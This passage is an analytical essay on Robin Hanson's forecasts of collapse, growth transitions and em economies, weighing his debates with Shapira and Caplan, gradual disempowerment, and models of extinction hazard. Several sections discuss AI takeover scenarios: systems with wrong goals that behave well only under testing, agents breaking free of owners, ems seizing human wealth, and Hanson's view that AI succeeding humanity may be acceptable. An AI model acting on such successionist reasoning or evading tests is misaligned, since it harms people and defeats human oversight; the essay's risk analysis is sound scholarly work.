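The size of the declines is also hard to verify. Hanson's post doesn't specify whether population, output or something else fell by 80%. If it was population, the figure conflicts with the usual estimates. Rome and Han China each had perhaps 50 to 60 million people at their height, and the world had about 170 million in the year 1. Hanson says the two empires fell at roughly the same time. If each had lost 80% of its people, the world population would have fallen by about half, but the usual estimates show it rising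 slightly between the years 1 and 600. Those estimates are poor, but they would have to be very wrong for both empires to have lost that many people.

A more likely explanation is that governments, cities and long-distance trade declined much more than population did. People kept farming in Rome's provinces after Roman rule ended. In that case, the historical pattern might support a forecast of severe decline in trade or government, but it doesn't support the forecast of 1.6 billion people.

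One of Hanson's readers objects that past civilisations usually lost ground to rivals. Rome, for example, took territory and trade from its neighbours and later lost them to others. The reader argues that a civilisation that covers the whole world has no outside rival. Hanson accepts that invasion is much less plausible today, but says it is only one of the ten leading explanations for why civilisations fall, and the rest could still apply. The archaeologist Tim Kohler gives him some support in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), saying that external shocks such as droughts are often only triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

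Having no rivals would also affect recovery. When a past civilisation fell, its neighbours often kept its useful knowledge and sometimes took over its land. A worldwide civilisation would have no neighbours to do this. So if the objection is right, a worldwide civilisation is less likely to fall, but its fall would probably be worse.

The size of the economy after a collapse also depends on when the collapse happens. If the world economy grew twentyfold and then fell by 80%, it would still be four times its present size, whereas the same fall tomorrow would leave it at a fifth of its present size.

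### How long states last

Data on states cover many more cases, and the researchers who collected them did not choose only famous collapses. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. The lifetimes closely fit an exponential curve:

P(lasting at least t years) = e^(−t/298)

This implies that an empire has about a 28% chance of ending in any century, whether it is young or old. An earlier study of 41 empires by Samuel Arbesman found the same pattern with an average lifespan of about 220 years, which gives a 37% chance per century. If the pattern is right, citizens of an old empire have no reason to think its age makes it safer.

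A larger study reached a different conclusion about the role of age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues examined 324 pre-modern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. The average lifespan was about 200 years, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). The website Resilience reports that the team found the rising risk in two separate databases.

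The two results may differ because the researchers counted empires differently. Ciliberti's source counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Merging the dynasties would add a very long-lived empire to the data, and splitting Rome from Byzantium would remove one. Choices like these can easily change whether an empire's age seems to affect its chance of surviving.

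These studies support Hanson's general claim that political orders rarely last. They give much less support to his forecast of an 80% decline, because a state can end without its people suffering a catastrophe. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes a database of more than 440 states, one of the two that Scheffer's team used. An "end" in this database can be the collapse of a whole society, a change of dynasty, or a move from republic to empire, as in Rome. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from changes of ruler in a later version.

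Kemp also leaves out "civilisations" as a category, because there is no accepted way to decide when one begins or ends. He excludes the Maya and the Indus civilisation, both among Hanson's ten, along with 28 other societies, because it was unclear whether they were states or because experts could not agree on their dates. If the dates of the Maya and the Indus civilisation are that uncertain, it is hard to say precisely how far they fell or how long it took.

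An empire's size gives little warning of its end. Ciliberti estimated size by counting the modern countries that each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size, stayed there and then ended suddenly. Longer-lived empires usually shrank during the last fifth of their existence, but were often still large when they collapsed. Neither pattern looks much like the decline over two and a half centuries that Hanson describes. But the studies measure different things, and a region's economy could keep shrinking long after its government collapsed.

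It isn't clear how much this applies to modern states. Resource reports that Scheffer's team left out modern states partly because they now work in fundamentally different ways. But in a University of Exeter news release, Scheffer warns that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. Both may be true, since unfairness and scarcity could still cause unrest even if the lifespans of earlier states no longer apply.

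### A fall in numbers and extinction

Even if Hanson's forecast came true in full, humanity would easily survive, with about as many people as in 1900. The forecast 80% decline over 250 years averages about 0.6% a year, which could happen through low birth rates without anyone dying early. Hanson bases his forecast partly on the historical pattern and partly on what he calls cultural drift.

Extinction would require a far more extreme catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* explains that it would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would take ten successive falls of 80% to reduce a population of 8 billion to about 800.

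A collapse could still raise the risk of extinction, because a smaller and poorer population would be less able to deal with the next disaster and might never regain its earlier technology. But past collapses provide little evidence about this risk, because they were regional and people elsewhere were always doing better.

### Choosing what to count

Estimates of hazard, the probability of being wiped out per unit of exposure, differ greatly for the same history depending on whether the unit is a year, a doubling or a transition. Humans and their ancestors have survived the two million years since Hanson's forager era began. The table applies Laplace's rule to that period in three ways.

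| Unit | Number survived | Estimated chance of being wiped out in the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 20,000 | 1 in 20,002 |
| Doubling of world output | about 26 | 1 in 28 |
| Growth transition | 3 | 1 in 5 |

*One record of survival, counted in different units.*

If the next century includes a transition, the estimated risk could be 1 in 20,002 if we count past survival in centuries or 1 in 5 if we count it in transitions, a difference of about 4,000-fold. The right unit depends on the danger. Centuries suit asteroids, which arrive at the same rate however fast the economy grows. Dangers from new technology are more likely to depend on doublings or transitions. The estimate from transitions is high mainly because so few have happened that they provide little evidence, rather than because of any close escape.

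People who disagree about which cases to use often can't settle the matter by looking at the cases. *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls this "reference class tennis", in which each person insists that their own set of cases is the relevant one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thinks past cases are a poor guide when the underlying causes have changed, and that people should instead think through the causes and draw only rough conclusions. On Hanson's subject, for example, he says nobody should claim to know that the economy will double every month to every year in the next growth mode. Hanson replies that it is easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar situations, so people should prefer categories that experts have already found useful on related problems.

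*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. This is sensible, but when one class gives a far higher risk than the others, the combined risk depends almost entirely on how much weight that class is given. If centuries and transitions each get half the weight, the combined risk is about 10%, nearly all of it from the transitions. If transitions get only a tenth of the weight, the risk is still about 2%, which is 400 times the estimate from centuries alone.

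The choice of what counts as failure has a similar effect. Ciliberti's empires had a 28% chance of ending each century, about 250 times the modest upper limit on the chance of natural human extinction. So a person could be almost certain that humanity will survive the next century's natural disasters and still have good reason to doubt that their own state will.

The hardest choice in judging a future transition is whether to treat humanity as a single survivor or as one of the peoples who might lose. In every earlier transition, some humans had the new way of producing things, so the species gained even when most of the peoples those humans met did not. If machines do the work in the next era, all of humanity could be in the position foragers were in when farmers arrived, and the species' record of surviving three transitions out of three would be the wrong one to use.

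## Whether humans could survive the next transition

Hanson expects people to come through the next transition better than most foragers came through the arrival of farming, at least at first. He made the case in *The Age of Em* and again in 2023, and it rests on four premises:

- Each innovation is small compared with the world economy, so large parts of the world speed up together and no single project pulls far ahead.
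- The change takes about a decade, which leaves time to test the new machines and correct mistakes.
- People own the land, buildings and companies from which the new economy grows, so they become rich even if nobody will pay for their work.
- The machines need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and the same institutions protect people.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

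Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued since 2008 about a scenario called "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson accepts that this is possible, but he thinks it requires an unlikely combination of events:

- A small project finds a single innovation of enormous power.
- It keeps everyone else from using that innovation.
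- The resulting system outperforms people and rival machines at nearly everything, and avoids the waste and infighting of large organisations.
- It acts on plans of its own and is not just a tool.
- Its goals turn out to be badly wrong although it passed its tests, and nobody notices in time.

Hanson's main evidence is that progress usually comes in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gave the example of locomotives. The performance of the best locomotive available rose unevenly from about 1800, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the most cited scientific papers in every field receive a fairly small share of all citations.

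These examples may be a poor guide to AI that does AI research, because a locomotive can't design a better locomotive. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, debated Hanson in 2024. In his later analysis, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he argues that past growth contains no data on this kind of AI, so forecasters have to work out what would drive its progress.

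The two men disagree about what made people so powerful. Shapira thinks it was general intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching almost any goal, and expects engineers to build a single machine with far more of it than any brain has. Hanson thinks people overtook other apes mainly because they copy one another so well, which lets useful discoveries accumulate and spread. If so, a brilliant machine working alone would still depend on the rest of the world. Shapira replies that one part of a giant AI could pass a discovery to all the others in less than a millisecond.

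He also offers chess as a test. In 1970, someone could have argued that people play well because they share centuries of books and recorded games. The program AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But a chess program can quickly play millions of games, each with a clear result, whereas someone trying to build a better factory may wait years for a result.

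The historical evidence gives only limited support to the idea that the whole world speeds up together. Industry began in Britain, which had about 1% of the world's people in 1800, and spread as other countries copied it. Shapira adds that only the human world sped up, while apes lost their habitat. AI research also shows that one part of the economy can accelerate alone, since METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while world output grew at its usual rate. That doubling is still very far from what one company would need to overtake the world.

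Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, puts the chance that AI dooms humanity at about 50% and reports that Hanson puts it below 1%. Hanson reached his figure by multiplying the probabilities of several assumptions. Seven assumptions with even odds give

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

Shapira objects that the assumptions are not independent. For example, if a system has already improved a thousandfold and has the wrong goals, its owners have probably failed to monitor it properly. If the first assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each of the other six has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven are true is 0.5 × 0.9^6, or about 27%. We can therefore infer little about the risk from the number of assumptions unless we also know how closely they are connected.

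Most of Shapira's worry does not depend on foom. He gave doom a 50% chance and foom only 10% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), so at least 40 of the 50 percentage points must come from other scenarios. In the June 2026 debate *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, he claimed that people would eventually die out even if the first superintelligent machines had the right goals.

### Whether a decade is enough

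Hanson bases his estimate of a decade on the growth record. In his model, each earlier transition took less time than the old economy took to double, so a transition out of today's economy should take less than about 20 years.

He thinks this would leave enough time because developers test AI agents often and in great detail. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that an AI would have to change suddenly and radically to start trying to kill everyone. But testing can miss serious faults even in ordinary software. In 2012, an error called Heartbleed entered a program that protected much of the world's web traffic, and nobody reported it until 2014. It would be even harder to catch a system that behaved well only when people were testing it.

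Hanson would also watch how many jobs machines are taking, and increase work on safety when the number starts to climb. Shapira thinks this warning would come too late. He compares people to tigers watching the first factories go up in the late 1700s, which would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. People can respond much faster than tigers can evolve, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. Still, governments would have trouble even measuring the growth of an industry that doubled every month.

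In 2019 Hanson argued that it was too early to do much about AI risk. He asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prevent nuclear war or social media addiction, when they would have known too little about either to do anything useful. He thought researchers should build a field only shortly before they need it. His argument was reasonable if human-level AI was at least a century away, as he believed. But AI systems already write most of their developers' code, so by his reasoning it is probably time to work on controlling them.

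His advice about money was different. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said the change to an em economy might take only five years, so people should prepare without waiting for clear signs. He recommended making sure that everyone has assets or insurance. The two pieces of advice are compatible because people can insure against losing their jobs without knowing how the machines will work.

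### Living on capital

A growing em economy could make its owners very rich. If output doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. Suppose humans begin the year owning everything and end it owning 1%. If the value of capital rises in line with output, they will have about 41 times as much wealth as they started with.

In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan thought it odd that Hanson called such people marginalized. He wrote that nobody would describe foragers that way if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. In a later Econlib exchange (2016), he asked whether anyone should feel sorry for the main shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars.

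But only people who owned the right things would benefit. In *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a podcast interview with Geoff Nielsen about ten years after the book appeared, Hanson points out that many landowners missed the gains from industry because they kept their fields instead of buying into factories. He recommends owning a little of everything. People with no savings couldn't do this, and would depend on relatives, charity or the government. The advice also fails if the owners of the most valuable new companies don't sell shares.

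Owning a company does not guarantee control over it. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that people would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy and pointed to the limited power of shareholders over public companies today. Managers already take some of what belongs to the owners, for example through excessive pay. Hanson argued in 2023 that people could tolerate AI managers taking two to four times as much. If human managers take 5% of a company's output and AI managers took 20%, the owners would still keep 80% of a much larger total.

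Some AI ventures might break free of their owners. Hanson thinks people as a whole would still do well if each venture was only a small part of the economy, because most of their wealth would be elsewhere. But this kind of diversification requires the failures to be mostly independent, and ems copied from the same person would tend to fail together. If that person would turn against an employer in certain circumstances, millions of copies might do so at the same time, in thousands of companies. Companies that all use the same AI model would have a similar problem.

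Hanson also denies that more intelligent agents are harder to control. He told AI Impacts that economists who study how owners get employees to serve the owners' interests have not found that this is harder with smarter employees. But their evidence comes from people, and Shapira expects the gap in ability between people and machines to be much larger than the gaps among people.

### Why the machines might spare people

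Hanson argues that ems would respect people's property for much the same reason that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. He thinks workers hold back mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next. The same laws, banks and governments protect both groups, so workers can't rob retirees without making their own property less safe. Affection plays a smaller part, since most workers have never met most retirees.

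He thinks AIs would have the same reason to leave people alone, as long as they shared these institutions. AIs with their own law, finance and government, perhaps in separate cities or islands, might start to ask what people were doing for them.

His own scenario is uncomfortably close to this. Ems would live in a few dense cities, leaving the rest of the Earth to people. The two groups could still share banks and courts, but a month's wait for a hearing would feel like a lifetime to a typical em, so ems would have good reason to set up their own faster courts.

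The fear of being next also weakens when attackers can clearly distinguish themselves from their victims. British settlers could take the Tasmanians' land without making their own titles less secure. Shapira gives the example of Jews in Poland in 1940, whom the law did not protect. Hanson can answer that robbing humans would set a dangerous precedent for many ems too, because they would eventually retire and become just as vulnerable. But a rule that let ems rob only biological humans would not threaten retired ems.

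How tempted ems would be to take people's property would depend on how much people owned. The table compares what ems would gain by taking all of it with what they could gain by letting the economy grow.

| People's share of all wealth | Increase in the ems' wealth if they took it | Time for ordinary growth to give the same increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11 hours |
| 10% | 11% | 5 days |
| 50% | 100% | 1 month |
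| 90% | 900% | 3.3 months |

*What ems would gain by seizing people's wealth, if the economy doubles every month.*

People would therefore be safer once their share was small, and even a 1% share could make them far richer than they are now. The most dangerous time would be near the beginning, when they still owned most of the economy. To a typical em, though, even 11 hours would feel like more than a year.

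Caplan thinks the speed of em life makes Hanson's hope much weaker than it looks. If each generation of ems has a probability h of seizing people's wealth, the chance that it happens within n generations is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Caplan sets h, the risk per em generation, at 0.5% and gets a risk of about 40% per human year, which would require about 102 em generations in that year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, a human year would contain 40 generations and the risk would be 18%. Both figures are alarming, but they depend on a value of h that Caplan chose for illustration.

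The risk might also change over time. In a summary for Econlib, Caplan argues that it would probably rise, because ems would develop a separate identity and friendships within a few em generations. They would vastly outnumber people, who would own much of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. But each generation that respected the law would make respecting it more of a habit.

In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan answered that Hanson had not explained what was wrong with the calculation. After the two debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

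That limit is much higher than the figure of less than 1% that Hanson gave in 2024, but the 30% applies if ems have already arrived, while the smaller figure comes from multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions behind a sudden takeover by one AI.

Caplan himself isn't worried about extermination. He expects employers to copy the most docile people they can find, and thinks machines with robot-like minds would leave people in charge. Hanson expects ems to be only somewhat more submissive than workers today. If Caplan is right, people would be safe mainly because employers had chosen docile minds to copy, and shared institutions would matter much less.

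### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could happen even if every AI does exactly what it is told. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025.

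The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so leaders who ignore people's interests usually suffer for it. If machines take over these roles, leaders will suffer less for ignoring those interests. A democracy with millions of unemployed citizens who have time to protest might also be at a disadvantage against a government that restricts civil liberties. Machines that communicate mostly with other machines would also increasingly influence culture.

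Each step could be a sensible choice for whoever takes it. A company that replaces its managers with better AI managers makes more money, and one that refuses may go out of business. So people could see where the process was leading and still have trouble stopping it.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because their governments can pay for armies and police without taxing many people. Many are autocracies. Norway is not, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests strong institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, whereas a fully automated state would not.

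People could gradually lose influence even as they became very rich. Suppose they start out owning the whole economy, which doubles every month, while their own investments grow by only 50% a month because the best opportunities go to faster investors. After a year they would be 130 times richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 3% without anyone breaking the law. They might then have too little influence to stop a change in the law that took their property.

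Hanson has responded to a related worry from Christiano, which he first took to be that owners would lose control of their AI agents. He replied that smarter agents are not known to cause more trouble. When Christiano said this wasn't his point, Hanson concluded that Christiano was worried about the redistribution of wealth, and told AI Impacts that any large social change could cause that. This is true, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and Duvenaud's argument. In earlier changes, people who lost wealth usually kept some bargaining power because someone still needed their work.

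### The transition after the next one

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two. He told MIT IDE that something else might follow, "I know not what", and told Caplan he could say little about what would happen to people after that. So even if all four premises are right, they support confidence only about that year or two.

They are also much weaker for a second transition. If a transition takes less time than the old economy takes to double, a transition out of an economy that doubles monthly would take less than a month. That might be long enough for fast-thinking ems to test the new technology and correct mistakes. Humans would have to trust the ems to do this for them.

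Wealth would also protect people less. They would own shares in the em economy, which might become as outdated as farmland did in the industrial revolution. People would have a few weeks at most to exchange those shares for whatever was becoming valuable. If the new era's inhabitants ignored em law, both ems and people would lose its protection.

The ems might have their own good reasons to prepare. Hanson points out that retired ems would care as much as people about what came next, and billions of ems could be working on the problem. But ems could also protect themselves by joining the new era, as Japan did with industry. People would find this much harder, because their brains could not run a thousand times faster.

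More than 200 human generations separated the spread of farming from the rise of industry, but the next two transitions could both happen within one government's term of office. Anyone deciding whether to welcome the first would therefore also have to consider the second.

A longer em era would delay the second transition but expose people to the ems for longer. At Caplan's assumed risk of 0.5% per generation, and with 40 generations a year, the chance that ems would seize people's wealth within ten years is 87%. People would be safe for long only if the risk per generation was far lower than Caplan assumes, or fell quickly as the ems' institutions stabilized.

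The second transition is uncertain. Hanson predicts it by extending a pattern with only three earlier cases, and the em economy might reach physical limits first. Without a second transition, people would not face the unknown successor to the em economy, but they would still have to live alongside the ems.

### AIs as descendants

In recent years Hanson has increasingly questioned whether biological humans must survive for humanity to succeed. In the Quillette essay he argues that AIs will be "literally our descendants". People pass on behavior through culture as well as DNA, and he thinks culture has been more important for at least ten thousand years. AI developers are now passing on human habits and values such as friendship, laughter, law and curiosity, and AIs will tend to pass them on to the machines they build.

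Hanson told Nielsen that he means this as a technical claim, not a metaphor. In evolutionary theory, he said, a descendant is something that exists because of you and has features you passed on to it. He thinks evolution made people suspicious of rivals but indulgent towards their children, and that those who fear AI are mistaking a child for a rival. He also notes that our ancestors might disown us for abandoning their gods and traditions.

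This definition is so broad that hardly any people could ever die out. English speakers got the words "canoe" and "hammock" from the Taíno, so by this definition they are Taíno descendants to a very small degree. Few would say this means the Taíno survived Columbus. Hanson can fairly reply that AIs will inherit far more than two words, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But we still need to decide how much they have to inherit, and which parts matter most.

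Evolutionary theory can explain why people care about their children, but not whether they should care about machines in the same way. Caplan doubts that simulated people, or ems, would be conscious. If they were not, a civilisation of ems could preserve every human custom without any of its members experiencing anything.

Hanson gave Caplan some numbers for his own values, which Caplan published on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 for the worst possible future to 10 for the best, he rated the outcomes as follows:

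- 2 if humanity continues without AI until it dies out naturally
- 5 if the em era arrives
- 4.9 if the em era arrives and biological humans die out a year later

On this scale, the extinction of biological humans would cancel only a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em era. Caplan thought human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a loss of 0.1 is still huge, because the total value of the future is huge. Even so, his ratings imply that he would choose an em era certain to end in human extinction over a future without AI.

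His low rating for a future without AI is linked to his forecast that present-day civilisation will fall anyway. According to The Trajectory, another podcast that interviewed him, he expects a more adaptive successor to replace it. He told Nielsen that the successors could be groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have doubled about every 20 years for a century, and that they might reject democracy and gender equality. If he is right, keeping AI out would not preserve today's way of life either, but the successors would at least be human.

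The idea that machines might rightfully succeed people has drawn growing opposition. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls the idea's supporters "AI successionists" and argues for a new humanism in response.

Hanson's argument also has a limit, which he partly acknowledges. His Quillette essay compares AIs to future people living in space. He says it makes no sense to treat space people as rivals before any exist, but once both groups exist, it might make sense for people on Earth to defend their own side. The same would be true of people and AIs. Someone alive during the em era could accept that the ems were humanity's descendants and still have good reason to want protection from them.

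## Adding up the risk over several transitions

A population with a 90% chance of surviving each growth transition has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. This calculation treats the risk as a fixed amount per transition. The risk might instead build up with every year, or with every doubling of the economy. When growth is very fast, these assumptions give very different totals.

### One future, three totals

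Suppose the industrial economy lasts another 40 years, doubling every 20, and is followed by an era in which output doubles every month for ten months. Two more eras follow, each growing 150 times as fast as the one before and lasting ten doublings. A 150-fold increase in growth rate is about the size of the jumps in Hanson's CES fit.

| By the end of | Length of era | 0.1% a year | 1% a doubling | 10% a transition |
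|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industrial era | 40 years | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| The first fast era | 10 months | 4.0% | 11% | 10% |
| The second fast era | 2 days | 4.0% | 20% | 19% |
| The third fast era | 20 minutes | 4.0% | 28% | 27% |

*Total chance of extinction so far, for three ways of counting hazard.*

If risk accumulates per year, the three fast eras together add less than a tenth of a percentage point because they are so short. If it accumulates per doubling or per transition, almost all of the risk comes after the industrial era, since ten doublings add the same risk whether they take two centuries or two days.

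The last two columns are close only because ten doublings at 1% carry about the same risk as one transition at 10%. If the first fast era lasted 50 doublings, its risk would be about 40% counted by doublings but still 10% counted by transitions.

The three rates are only illustrative. Of the first two, the yearly rate implies the higher risk at today's pace of growth, because a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 2% over a 20-year doubling. It implies the lower risk only when the economy doubles in less than ten years.

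As with past records, whether to count risk by time or by transition depends on the danger. A nuclear missile on alert could go off by accident on any day, whereas a struggle over who controls a new kind of production may happen only once per transition.

Some dangers might also depend on how fast the inhabitants live. The ten months of the first fast era would feel like about 830 years to an em running at a typical speed. If wars among ems carried a 0.1% risk of extinction per year of em experience, the risk over the whole era would be about 57%.

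### Waiting and advancing

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies Bostrom's distinction between state and step hazard to AI development. State hazard builds up each month that people live with a dangerous technology, while step hazard comes from each advance to a more powerful one. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to build up.

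The two kinds can be added together. If the total hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI at full speed for 18 months would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the formula, that makes H about 1.39.

Delay can also reduce step hazard if people use it to learn. In Gan's model, a company's computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can therefore repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. One such plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within its limits on danger and delay. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the model shows only how delay could help.

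### When lasting survival is possible

Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks of successive transitions, each for a population that has survived all the earlier ones, and let each be below 1. Lasting survival has a positive probability only if these risks add up to a finite total. The proof takes two lines:

- Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the chance of surviving n transitions is at most e^(−(r₁ + … + rₙ)), which falls to zero if the total is infinite.
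- If the total is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than ½, so the chance of surviving all of those is above ½, and the chance of reaching that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

A constant risk fails this test however small it is. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each transition, the risks add up to 20% and the chance of surviving every transition is about 81%. Risks that fall more slowly can still add up to infinity, as in the series 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, where the nth risk is 10% divided by n.

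Physical limits cap the number of transitions, but the chance of surviving all of them could still be tiny. Karnofsky's count of the galaxy's atoms leaves room for about 234 more doublings, or two in the industrial era and then 23 eras of ten doublings each. The sum of 23 risks is always finite, so the condition for a positive chance of survival holds. If the risk is 10% per transition, the chance of surviving all 23 is about 9%. If it is 50%, the chance is about one in eight million.

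Over so few transitions, the size of the risks matters more than whether an endless series would converge. Under the slowly falling series above, a population cannot survive forever, but it has a 68% chance of getting through 23 transitions.

Capping growth also does nothing about risks that accumulate with time rather than with growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that any constant yearly risk of extinction makes extinction certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation would last 1,000 years on average and have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

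The limits to growth could themselves kill people. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé 2026) compares industrial growth to a cancer and puts its thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of superintelligent AI. On that view, a small number of future transitions would not mean that the total risk is low.

### Why faster growth might be safer

So humanity can last only if the yearly hazard falls towards zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if the hazard is going to fall, people should usually want it to fall sooner.

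In their first model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A. Total hazard is then

H = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level. Suppose the dangerous technologies carry a hazard of 0.5% a year and people need 100 years to get past them. The risk of catastrophe is 39%. If people get past them in 50 years, it is 22%.

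People living through the faster version might well think it a mistake, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner and the yearly hazard might rise, but their total risk would be lower. Stopping for good would be the worst option in this model, since any constant hazard is eventually fatal. Losing a century of progress would not help either. A world set back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

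The second model explains why the hazard might fall. People can give up some consumption to make the world safer, for example by banning risky products or paying for early detection of epidemics. If x is the share of possible consumption they keep, the yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

with β greater than α and both positive. Technology by itself makes the world more dangerous. While people are poor, they keep everything and the hazard rises. As they grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive matters more to them, so they give up a growing share for safety. The hazard rises, peaks and falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists have described pollution in a similar way.

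In their illustration, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and moving technology ten years ahead would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. With their parameters, each doubling of technology eventually cuts the yearly hazard by about 13%. That reduction takes 35 years at 2% growth, but would take one month if technology doubled monthly.

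Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. The small gain from ten years of progress shows that the benefit of a single push might be modest.

The argument also needs safety to speed up along with everything else. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves only with the calendar:

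δ = (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

If technology grows slowly, with k at 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows faster, with k at 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This is a serious worry about an em era, because courts and treaties run by people would still move at human speed while technology changed every week.

Step hazard weakens the case further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term Ȧ^ζ to the hazard, where ζ measures how strongly danger depends on the speed of progress. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. When ζ is 1, the risk from each new technology doesn't depend on how quickly it arrives, so faster progress brings any catastrophe forward without changing its probability.

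A good safety policy widens the range in which speed helps, because some precautions protect against many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new diseases costs the same whether one risky laboratory is operating or ten. Protective equipment, however, has to go into every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula favours shared precautions like sewage testing.

A reader commenting on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that most of the danger should go away if growth stopped, and that a sudden, large leap in technology should itself be very dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model implies the opposite in both cases. The commenter's view fits untested AI better, while the model fits nuclear weapons better, because they would still exist if research ended tomorrow.

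Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. They add, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. So their case for growth may not extend to an economy that doubles every month.

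### Whether the danger is temporary

All of this assumes that the danger will pass. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised people who take that for granted. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he disputes the belief that high risk today makes reducing it overwhelmingly important.

A simple version of his argument uses a constant risk r per century. The expected number of further centuries humanity completes is

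(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% in every century, a population can expect to survive four centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average to five. If the risk is 1% a century, doing the same raises it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because the later centuries are as dangerous as before. Preventing a catastrophe now secures a vast future only if the risk later becomes very small.

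The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, the average risk per century would have to be about 0.07%, some 240 times lower. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk over one period with the total risk. Anyone who proposes to cut the total risk over a very long future assumes that the risk will be tiny in nearly every later century.

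One popular reason for expecting this is that people will settle other planets. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, Thorstad replies that settlement would reduce some risks but probably not the most worrying ones, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI. A virus, for example, could reach Mars on the same ships as the settlers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the claim that the danger is temporary has mostly been asserted without a strong defence, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. The curve shows how the danger could pass, but it assumes that governments choose the best level of safety given how much they care about the future. Pollution is also an easier problem, because people can see smog, complain about it and try again if the first law fails, but they can't learn from an extinction. And a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost, while most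 of the benefit goes to everyone else.

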